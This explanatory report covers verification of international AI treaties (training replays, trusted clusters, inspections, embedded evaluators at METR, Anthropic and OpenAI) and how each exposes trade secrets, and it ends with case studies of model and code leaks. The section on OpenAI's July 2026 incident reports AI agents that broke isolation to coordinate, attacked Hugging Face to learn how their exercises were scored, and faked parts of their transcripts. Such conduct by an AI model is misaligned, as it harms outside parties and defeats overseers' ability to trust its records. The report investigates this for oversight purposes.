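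An invented model with a single weight, w, shows what happens inside. The model multiplies an input by w to predict a number. After each step, w changes by the learning rate times the error times the input. Suppose the segment starts at w = 1 and has two steps:

- In step one the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and the learning rate is 0.1. The model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so w rises by 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8, to 1.8.
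- In step two the input is 1 and the right answer is 3, and the schedule has cut the learning rate to 0.05. The model predicts 1.8, which is 1.2 too low, so w rises by 0.05 × 1.2 × 1 = 0.06, to 1.86.

The host supplies the saved snapshot, 1.86, and the computer confirms that its hash matches the one on the chip. The replay also ends at 1.86, so the segment passes. If the host had tried to hide the cut by declaring a learning rate of 0.1 throughout, the replay would have ended at 1.92 and failed.

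The host can't keep its schedule out of the replay, then, and the same goes for most of its methods. To run a segment, the computer needs:

- the starting weights, along with any running averages that the training method keeps between steps
- the batches of data for that segment, in their original order
- the training code, including the model's architecture
- the hyperparameters, including the learning rate at each step and the seed for any random choices
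- the later checkpoint or snapshot to compare with the result

Replaying one percent of a training run takes about one percent of the data but nearly all of the recipe, because the same code runs at every step. Replaying only a sample saves computing and keeps most of the dataset from inspectors, but it does very little to protect the ideas.

### What the machine processes and what people learn

Shavit proposes keeping people away from the inputs by running the replay on a trusted cluster, a group of chips that both sides have checked, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The inspector supplies the hashes and the host supplies the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, runs the segment and outputs "passed" or "failed". It can then run other agreed tests on the same material, such as measuring the finished model's performance or searching a sample of the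 data for forbidden content.

If everything works, the cluster handles terabytes of weights and the entire training method, while the inspector sees only some hashes and a verdict. The inspector can still learn a little about the training run. Shavit proposes hashing the training data item by item, so the inspector could count the hashes to find out how many items the host used. He also says that the host may have to disclose the distance between successive checkpoints, which helps the inspector decide where to look. In the example above, those distances are 0.8 and 0.06. The learning rate is one of many things that affect them, so a long series of distances might give an expert a rough idea of the learning-rate schedule.

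The verdict can also reveal secrets if the inspector is free to choose the question. If a learning rate lies between 0.00001 and 0.01, ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range would determine it to within about one percent. Extracting the trillion weights the same way would take 16 trillion questions. A one-word output therefore protects an artifact almost perfectly, but it protects an idea only if the host can control what the inspector asks.

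Harack and colleagues would let both sides review the programs before they run. Inspectors have a reason to resist this, because a host that knows their tests for faked transcripts can prepare for them. Shavit suggests that inspectors build up secret tests, much as the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A host that agreed to secret tests would be letting code it hasn't reviewed read its trade secrets.

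Trade secrets are least protected when a replay fails. In Shavit's design a failure prompts an investigation, and Harack and colleagues suggest bringing in human assessors when an automated check finds a problem. The assessors would presumably want to see the code and settings that produced the mismatch. An honest host can face this too, since a tolerance set too tightly will fail honest runs along with fraudulent ones. A looser tolerance would spare the honest host an investigation but make cheating easier.

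Harack and colleagues propose that assessors work inside a closed facility, send out only a one-bit judgment, and accept a multi-year ban on working for governments or leading AI firms. In extreme cases assessors might have to live in isolation for years, though Harack and colleagues consider this unworkable in most situations. They also doubt that a person could add much to what software finds in a huge dataset or a finished model. People are more useful for reviewing small documents they can understand, but they can also remember those documents.

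### How close the replay is to working

Shavit presented a design with open problems, some of them serious. The replay builds on proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme meant to show who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Cheating would be harder to catch under a treaty, because the host has the genuine transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing on the fake than on the original run.

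One defence is for the host to log a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know what weights it will have to account for. But in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, much of the training data doesn't exist until training is under way. Shavit doesn't see an obvious way to extend the defence to this case.

The chips are another obstacle. Harack and colleagues describe the snapshot feature as speculative hardware that isn't yet available, and build their own proposals around other devices. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe two alternatives that inspectors could fit around existing chips: taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. They conclude that states could eventually combine several independent methods, but that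 many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against serious attempts to cheat.

The more recent *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, so nothing has to be put on the chip. The device hashes everything that passes, and the inspector receives only the hashes. The host stores the traffic and, when challenged, sends the relevant part to a closed facility that replays the work.

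An optical splitter gives the host its own copy of the light signal that goes to the inspector, so the host can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a host that misreported one record in a thousand. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

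Their design is for data centres that serve finished models to customers. It would make the results of undeclared work hard to smuggle out, but it wouldn't directly stop the work. It also leaves the replay to the closed facility, so it needs the trusted cluster just as Shavit's design does. Harack and colleagues think building such a facility could plausibly start at once, but they name security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart say mutually trusted computing would be hard to achieve.

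Scher and Thiergart also say, as encouragement, that more access can often make up for missing technology. If the special chips aren't ready, inspectors can visit more often and see more. This is bad for a host with ideas to protect, because the treaty then relies more on human inspection.

### Reading the developer's code and records

Wasil and colleagues also propose sending inspectors to AI developers to check that they run only authorised code, carry out the required tests of their models and take safety seriously. The inspectors might review code, documents and training transcripts, and interview key staff. The closest precedent they find is the IAEA, but AI inspectors would need expertise in software and in how companies develop AI.

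Wasil and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by limiting inspectors' access. Inspectors would learn enough to establish that no forbidden training run is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the computers are doing. This can work when the rule forbids runs of a certain size. It's much less clear how it could work for another use they propose, finding unauthorised algorithms. An inspector can't establish that a company avoids a certain algorithm without knowing, or having a machine find out, which algorithms it does use.

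A review of code and records exposes ideas in the form that is easiest to take away. An inspector can learn from a research memo why a method works and which alternatives failed, and can interview a researcher about whatever the memo leaves out. None of this requires the weights or the full dataset, so the host can leave both on its servers.

Wasil and colleagues mention that a host could cheat by hiding the code or by moving the work to an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer. Both possibilities give inspectors a reason to ask for wide access, since inspectors who see only the folders the host selects can check little outside them.

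### Limits on computing and limits on research

Under a limit on computing, the inspector checks an amount of computation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that such a limit can apply to the total number of operations or to the number per second, and that the treaty must also state which types of chip count. Sometimes the hardware alone is enough to show compliance. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second can't complete more than 2.6 × 10^25 operations in thirty days. If the treaty allows 10^26 operations per training run, nothing those chips did in that month could have broken the limit, whatever methods the host used.

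After 116 days the same chips could reach the limit, and the inspector would need to know how the host had used them. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which the host registers what its chips did, the inspector verifies as many entries as possible, and the host then shows that the unverified hours are too few for a forbidden run. A replay can verify the entries. It would run the host's tricks on the cluster, but only to confirm how much computing was done, and no person has to know what the tricks are.

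Inspectors might still see code under such a treaty. Scher and Thiergart consider sorting chip activity by outside measurements such as power consumption, and they note that temporary access to the code would help by showing inspectors what known workloads look like. Inspectors would remember the methods they saw even after that access ended.

A limit on computing also weakens as methods improve. From 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a given performance halved every eight months. If that continues, a limit left unchanged for two years will end up permitting a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start. This is why MIRI's researchers want to restrict research as well.

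Scher (2026) bases *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* on a draft international agreement that he and others wrote in 2025. The draft would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence by controlling chips and restricting research. Some research would continue under monitoring, and some would be illegal. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could go on serving their existing models but would have to stop research into more capable ones. Scher examines how governments could check that people obey the restrictions, but doesn't try to settle which research would be allowed and which would be illegal.

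Inspectors could not find all AI research by counting chips. Scher cites an analysis of two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of the innovations used in them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide. Some of the most valuable ideas need large experiments to show that they work, and those experiments would be easier to detect. Evidence of the rest is mainly in files and people's memories.

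Many of his 28 possible mechanisms therefore target those places. Inspectors might work full-time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. They might oversee monitoring software on researchers' computers, interview the researchers, or search offices and files under an international warrant. Companies might have to register research plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. A reviewer of such plans could learn of an idea before the company had tested it.

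Some rules about methods are precise enough for a machine to check, such as Shavit's example of a limit on the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning. The trusted cluster could measure that share and output only whether it was within the limit. But a ban on new training algorithms requires somebody to decide what counts as new. That person must understand the method and compare it with what others already do, which takes the kind of expert who could put the method to use.

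In one of Scher's 28 mechanisms, an AI system would do part of this work. It would screen the company's code, experiment logs and research documents and output only findings relevant to the treaty, such as that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm. He worries that inspectors could not be sure the review happens every time it should, that someone might manipulate the AI system, and that the system itself might sabotage the verification.

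Even in his example, the inspectors learn that the company has found a new training algorithm, which a rival would very much like to know. If the company disputes the finding, a person will probably have to look at the code.

A research ban exposes the host's ideas more than other treaties do, but it also lowers their value the most as long as it holds, which should reassure the host. A stolen training trick is worth less if nobody can legally use it to train a better model. Under a limit on computing alone, everyone may go on training up to the limit, so better methods become the main way to get ahead, and a stolen trick is worth more than before.

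If the treaty collapses, the inspectors' governments will know things they can use at once. Inspectors who remember what they see are also a problem for the treaty while it lasts, since one of the 28 mechanisms is meant to keep AI algorithms from spreading.

### Exposure by inspection method

The table shows what each inspection would require if it worked as intended. "Read by people" includes what people hear in an interview. The row on failed replays is an inference from the proposals of Shavit and of Harack and colleagues, which do not specify exactly what an investigator would see.

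| Inspection | Weights | Datasets | Architecture and schedules | Training tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and tracing cables | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed, though cables give hints | Not needed |
| Collecting snapshot hashes from chips | Processed by machine only | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Hashing the traffic of a data centre that serves a finished model, then replaying samples | Processed by machine only | Not needed | Architecture processed by machine only; schedules not needed | Not needed |
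| Training replay that passes | Processed by machine only | Sampled batches processed by machine only | Processed by machine only | Processed by machine only |
| Investigation after a failed replay | Processed by machine only | Samples possibly read by people | Read by people | Read by people |
| Automated review of code and records | Not needed | Not needed, unless the treaty restricts data | Processed by machine only | Processed by machine only, though a finding may reveal that a trick is new |
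| Human review of code and records | Not needed | Samples read by people if the treaty restricts data | Read by people | Read by people |
| Interviews and resident inspectors | Not needed | Not needed | Read by people | Read by people |

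## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

Nobody yet inspects AI companies under a treaty, but in 2026 a few companies let outside evaluators work on their premises, read internal records and question their staff. The companies invite these evaluators to assess whether their models are safe, not whether a state is violating a treaty, but the terms the evaluators work under are still good evidence of what AI companies fear an outsider will learn.

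Most of the examples involve METR, an American nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems. Earlier in the year, METR staff relied mainly on documents and remote access. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let them test internal models for a report in May, and the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report, METR staff read a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

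### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

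OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, during which they had access to:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
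- about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works
- nine OpenAI researchers, whom they interviewed in some depth

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. They also couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and closed it to its own researchers too. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that accounted for the other 5 percent of the agents, through OpenAI's programming interface, which returns answers, not the model's weights. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they held a copy of either model.

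Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need about 22 years to finish them all. The collection was therefore an artifact that nobody could memorize, though any page might have contained an idea. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts and read mostly the passages it selected. This probably limited what they learned about OpenAI's methods, but it also made the investigation less reliable. METR reports that Sol made errors that went unnoticed for some time and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive.

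OpenAI could redact any non-public information other than the general terms of the visit from the published report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one, citing intellectual property. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used, some figures, and part of a method for estimating how long certain interruptions had lasted. One agent had given itself a name, and OpenAI replaced the second half with "[big]". The report doesn't explain why, but the name may have included a number from which a rival could have learned something about how OpenAI runs its agents.

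The investigators had already seen everything that these redactions kept from the public. OpenAI probably protected more of its methods by limiting the investigation to seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen during training, which the investigators could not have answered without studying the training.

METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted considering, while editing, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong post about the report, one reader argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI had editorial control. Another guessed that OpenAI had restricted access to the research model mainly to protect research secrets.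 OpenAI has not confirmed this, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model only as an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

### Promises in September, contracts in autumn

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies for longer periods. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment.

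Both companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over publication because they worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

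On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing what they cover. Only METR has the highest of three planned tiers of access. The lowest tier is for narrow investigations, such as a review by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and publication at that tier requires Anthropic's approval.

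OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the evaluation, the evaluators may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and technical documents, and may talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo Research, which studies whether models might covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, partly by sampling answers from its checkpoints. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, which requires running the weights, but the quoted terms don't provide for a copy to leave OpenAI.

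thezvi argues that this falls well short of what Altman promised. The projects are short, the visitors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. On paper, though, OpenAI offers one thing that Anthropic withholds. The source code for a model normally shows its architecture, so an evaluator at OpenAI might learn the architecture if the company chooses to share that code.

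### What the confidentiality terms can stop

Companies use several measures to protect what evaluators see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the METR team received laptops from Anthropic. A company can restrict and monitor its own laptops, which makes copying harder, but the user can still read the screen. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Reuters also reports that discussions in October included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

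Having evaluators work on the premises mainly helps prevent copying. At OpenAI, the investigators began their first draft in the building. The company then sent the draft and some supporting material to their outside accounts, which presumably gave it a chance to check what was leaving. In describing these arrangements, METR mentions no sealed room and no ban on phones or notes.

OpenAI added an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. The evaluator still knows what the employee said, even if Apollo can't publish it.

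| Term | Copying | Seeing | Later disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a subject off limits, such as architecture at Anthropic | Stops it | Stops it, unless other records give the subject away | Leaves little to disclose |
| Supplying data on request, as OpenAI did in August | Limits it | Limits it | No effect on what the evaluator has seen |
| Company laptops | Make it harder | No effect | No effect |
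| Company staff watching the evaluators | Discourages it | Stops it only if they step in first | No effect |
| Redaction before publication | No effect | No effect | Stops publication but not private talk |
| Company confirmation of what employees say | No effect | No effect | Stops publication of some statements but not private talk |
| Contract clause on confidential information | No effect | No effect | Gives the company grounds to punish it |
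| Ban on working at two companies at once | No effect | No effect | Removes one route while it lasts |

Company laptops, limits on access and watchful staff help protect weights because they make copying harder. To protect an idea, companies have to keep the evaluator from seeing it or trust the evaluator to keep it secret.

Evaluators also have to protect the company information they take back to their own offices. METR (2026) sorts company data into four levels of sensitivity and puts architectures and training processes at the top. It keeps the two highest levels behind information barriers, so most of its researchers can't access them. These barriers reduce the number of people who know a secret, but some METR staff still have to know it.

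METR also disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for public models and used it to consume about $600,000 worth of computing credits. In May, METR accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. Attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had obtained anything non-public. The incidents give companies a good reason to keep files on their own machines, though company laptops would do less to protect what evaluators remember and might tell a colleague.

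### An evaluator has to connect the records

An investigator often has to put together what compartments keep apart, because one team's records may make sense only beside another's.

In METR's work at OpenAI, the company first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of an intrusion by AI agents. Tests, which OpenAI later repeated, suggested that this set covered only about 30 percent of the agents' activity in the attack. After OpenAI added a much larger set, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that had probably written them. They learned only then that some agents had faked parts of their own transcripts.

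The broader data concerned a single incident, so this doesn't show that the investigators worked out any of OpenAI's training methods. But a treaty inspector who received only the first selection would have missed something important, and an inspector from a rival state would also suspect that the host had chosen the selection to hide it.

Here is a hypothetical example of how an evaluator could learn a method this way. The evaluator wants to confirm that a company has declared all the computing behind a training run, and asks three teams for one record each:

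- The cluster team's log shows that a second job ran on 1,000 chips for six hours after each checkpoint.
- The data team's ledger shows that the training data shrank by a tenth after each of those jobs, from 10 trillion tokens to 9 trillion and then to 8.1 trillion.
- A software team's bug report notes that one job used scores from an old checkpoint and therefore kept text that the model could already predict well.

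By reading the log, the ledger and the bug report together, the evaluator learns a training method that fits in one sentence, without seeing any training code. The company uses its partly trained model to score the remaining data and discards the tenth that the model already predicts best. Separately, the log might describe a routine test, the ledger might show engineers removing duplicates, and the bug report looks like a complaint about an outdated file.

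Every request was reasonable. The second job used computing that counted towards the declared total, the ledger helped explain the job's purpose, and the bug report accounted for an odd entry in the ledger. The company could black out all three records in the published report, but the evaluator would still know the method.

Splitting the work among several evaluators would not help in this example, because someone would still have to combine their findings to check whether the three records agree. The METR team at Anthropic may be in a similar position. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on AI safety, so the team's six members could end up with a wider view of the company than most employees have.

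### Why evaluators want deeper access

In 2024 Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deep access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that an auditor with black-box access, who can only send a model questions and read its answers, can easily miss failures that appear only under unusual conditions. With access to the model's inner workings, the auditor could search for these failures more efficiently, or train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Access to data and development documents would help trace a problem to its cause. They also argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards could limit leaks.

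METR reached a similar position after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. METR says experiments that leave out part of the training data would also help. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and interviews, but they couldn't run the main model and had no mandate to study its training.

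The companies' worries are reasonable too, especially about architecture, because they are competing to build better models and a visitor can remember a design. But Reuters reports that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence of a model's risk. For example, some architectures could make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and an evaluator who isn't allowed to see the design is less likely to notice this before the model misbehaves.

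A dispute at OpenAI shows how seriously the company takes the danger. Around the beginning of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about the internal designs of its models. Security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of them had set messages in the Signal chats to disappear.

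The three fired researchers dispute OpenAI's account. They say they had raised concerns about new designs that could make models harder to understand, and that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and denies that the firings were about safety concerns, according to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

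OpenAI has not said publicly what information was involved, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a secret leaked. After such a conversation, a company can search phones and dismiss people, but if it is right that designs leaked, the outside researcher still knows them.

### When the evaluator answers to a rival state

METR has strong reasons to keep a company's secrets. It depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that leaked a model's architecture would probably never get inside another laboratory. The companies choose their evaluators, set the scope of each evaluation and can stop inviting them. If an evaluator breaks its contract, the company can sue, although a court can more easily punish a disclosure than undo it.

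An inspector from a rival state would be expected to report home. A ban on working for a competitor would offer little protection, since the inspector's own government may be the competitor, or may own or support one. Redactions would keep a secret out of the public report, but the inspector could still describe it privately to officials at home. The host would have no practical way to sue a foreign government over something one of its officials remembered.

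Inspectors also need to be able to trust the host. METR accepted OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted and saw no sign otherwise, but a rival state would want proof. It would also be wary of using the host's laptops, which could track its inspectors' searches or alter what they see. Inspectors would probably ask to bring their own equipment, and the host would then worry about copying.

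Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. A bank and its regulator normally answer to the same courts, and the regulator doesn't run a rival bank. Two states under an AI treaty would have no court with comparable power over both. Each could threaten to expel the other's inspectors, which might deter open abuse, but it would be hard to prove that a government had secretly passed a training method to its own laboratories.

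A treaty inspector might need less access than METR has at Anthropic. METR is looking for risks it can't fully specify in advance, while an inspector checking a limit on computing has a narrower task, much of which a machine might be able to do. If the inspector needs to read the records and question the staff, the host can't rely on most of the terms that protect it from a domestic evaluator. The host would have to decide before the visit what the inspector may see, and the other state would have to accept that the inspector can't check the rest.

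## Five leaks of weights, messages, documents and code

AI companies have already lost most of the kinds of secrets an inspector might see, though not to inspectors. Between 2022 and 2026, Meta and the French company Mistral lost model weights, a hacker read staff discussions at OpenAI, an engineer took design documents from Google, and Anthropic published source code by mistake. Most attempts to get the weights and documents back failed.

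### Weights passed on by authorised people

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 billion and 65 billion weights. Its researchers published the architecture, the sources of the training data and the learning-rate schedule, and reported that the largest model had taken about 21 days to train on 2,048 chips. Meta restricted only the weights, which it sent to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. LLaMA therefore separates ideas from artifacts unusually clearly, because Meta had published the ideas and was trying to control only the artifact.

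A week later, on 3 March, somebody posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models, about 235 gigabytes in total. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was presumably someone Meta had approved or someone who got the files from such a person.

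Meta could log each approved download, but it couldn't see the copying that leaked the models, because that happened on a computer it didn't control. If each recipient's files had carried a different hidden mark, Meta might have identified whose copy leaked, but the models would still have been public.

Meta told the technology site The Verge that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and defended how it released models. It also sent copyright notices asking code-sharing sites such as GitHub to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. The notices made the files slightly harder to find. Within about a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. People who could read the recipe for the model but had no data centre to train it now had the finished model. That July Meta let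 almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, and use it commercially.

Mistral's leak was similar. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company offered only through its own servers. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model. The customer had received a compressed version with a watermark, a pattern hidden in the weights that lets the owner recognise them. Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer.

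Mistral doesn't seem to have tried to recover the files. Mensch merely suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might credit the company. Users soon converted the weights into a format better suited to further training but couldn't restore the precision lost in compression.

This leak of an artifact also exposed a fact about Mistral's methods that can be stated in one sentence. Mensch confirmed that the company had built the model by further training Llama 2, to get something to its first customers quickly. Outsiders had begun to suspect this because the layout of the files matched Meta's model.

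### What a hacker read at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported this on 4 July 2024, citing people familiar with the incident. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

Keeping those systems separate apparently protected the weights but not the ideas in the forum. Employees had explained those ideas to colleagues there, which also made them easier for an intruder to understand.

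A company can detect an intrusion, and OpenAI found out about this one, though the Times doesn't explain how. If OpenAI's logs recorded which discussions the intruder opened, the company could list what was exposed, which it couldn't do after a careless conversation at a party. But the logs wouldn't show what the intruder understood or whom they told.

Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because no information about customers or partners had been stolen, and they didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The report mentions no attempt to recover anything, and it's hard to see what OpenAI could have asked for. Even if the hacker had deleted every saved message, at least one outsider would still have known the contents.

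Nobody has published what the discussions contained, so it is unclear how much the hacker gained. A private individual without a data centre could have done little with a training method except sell it, and some of what employees were discussing in early 2023 was probably common knowledge by the time the story appeared. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had written to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disputed his account of its security, including his description of this incident, and said it had dealt with the breach before he joined.

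### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

The loss at Google is much better documented because the case went to trial. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied text from Google's internal files into Apple Notes on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He did this from May 2022 to May 2023, and at the trial the government counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

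The documents described Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a special network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres, so he didn't have to break into anything.

Google's security system logged certain transfers out of the company's network, including Ding's uploads. Prosecutors say that passing the material through Apple Notes helped him evade immediate detection. Software that looks for known files would probably not have recognised the new PDFs. Google later learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own company, Zhisuan, and searched his past activity. It discovered the uploads around 29 December 2023, nineteen months after the first one.

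Three weeks earlier, Google had noticed that Ding had uploaded more files to a second personal account, and an investigator had questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work. On 8 December he signed a "Self-Deletion Affidavit", which stated that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything from Google that was not public. More than a thousand files he had uploaded earlier were still in his first account. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that he also downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which would have been after he signed the affidavit.

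Google then collected his work laptop and phone. On 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, the FBI searched his home and seized his devices. A week later agents obtained the contents of his cloud accounts and found the documents there.

Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. If that is right, the authorities may have recovered every copy. Nobody can be sure, because Ding spent nearly five months in China while the uploads were going on, and copying a PDF leaves no trace in the original.

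The searches couldn't take away what Ding had learned on the job. According to a Zhisuan document from November 2023, the company had experience with Google's computing platform and only had to "replicate and upgrade it". But no engineer remembers 14,000 pages of specifications, so seizing the files probably protected a lot of detail. Prosecutors argued that the files would have let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

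The damage was smaller than the number of pages suggests. Ding's lawyers pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents. According to a defence motion quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets not proved but still convicted Ding on every count.

In January 2026 a jury found former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He let the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than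 a year in prison, which was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

Both sides have appealed. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four companies linked to MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had accepted Zhisuan, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan. Sanctions can make it harder to profit from Google's designs, but they don't retrieve the designs.

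### Half a million lines of Claude Code

Anthropic leaked its own code. Its program Claude Code lets software engineers give coding tasks to a Claude model from a command line. The company distributes the program through npm, a public registry of software packages, in a scrambled form that computers can run but people find hard to read. At the end of March 2026, it published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a debugging file that links the scrambled code to the readable original.

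The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file on 31 March and announced it on X. Within hours other people had archived the whole codebase on GitHub, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the code at more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. The program calls Anthropic's models over the internet, so the code didn't include their weights. In a statement quoted in Gizchina's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code Source*, Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed.

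This was probably the easiest of the leaks to prevent. The source map was about 60 megabytes, and an automatic check before release could have rejected it. Once the package was public, though, a person downloading it to study the code looked the same as a customer installing an update.

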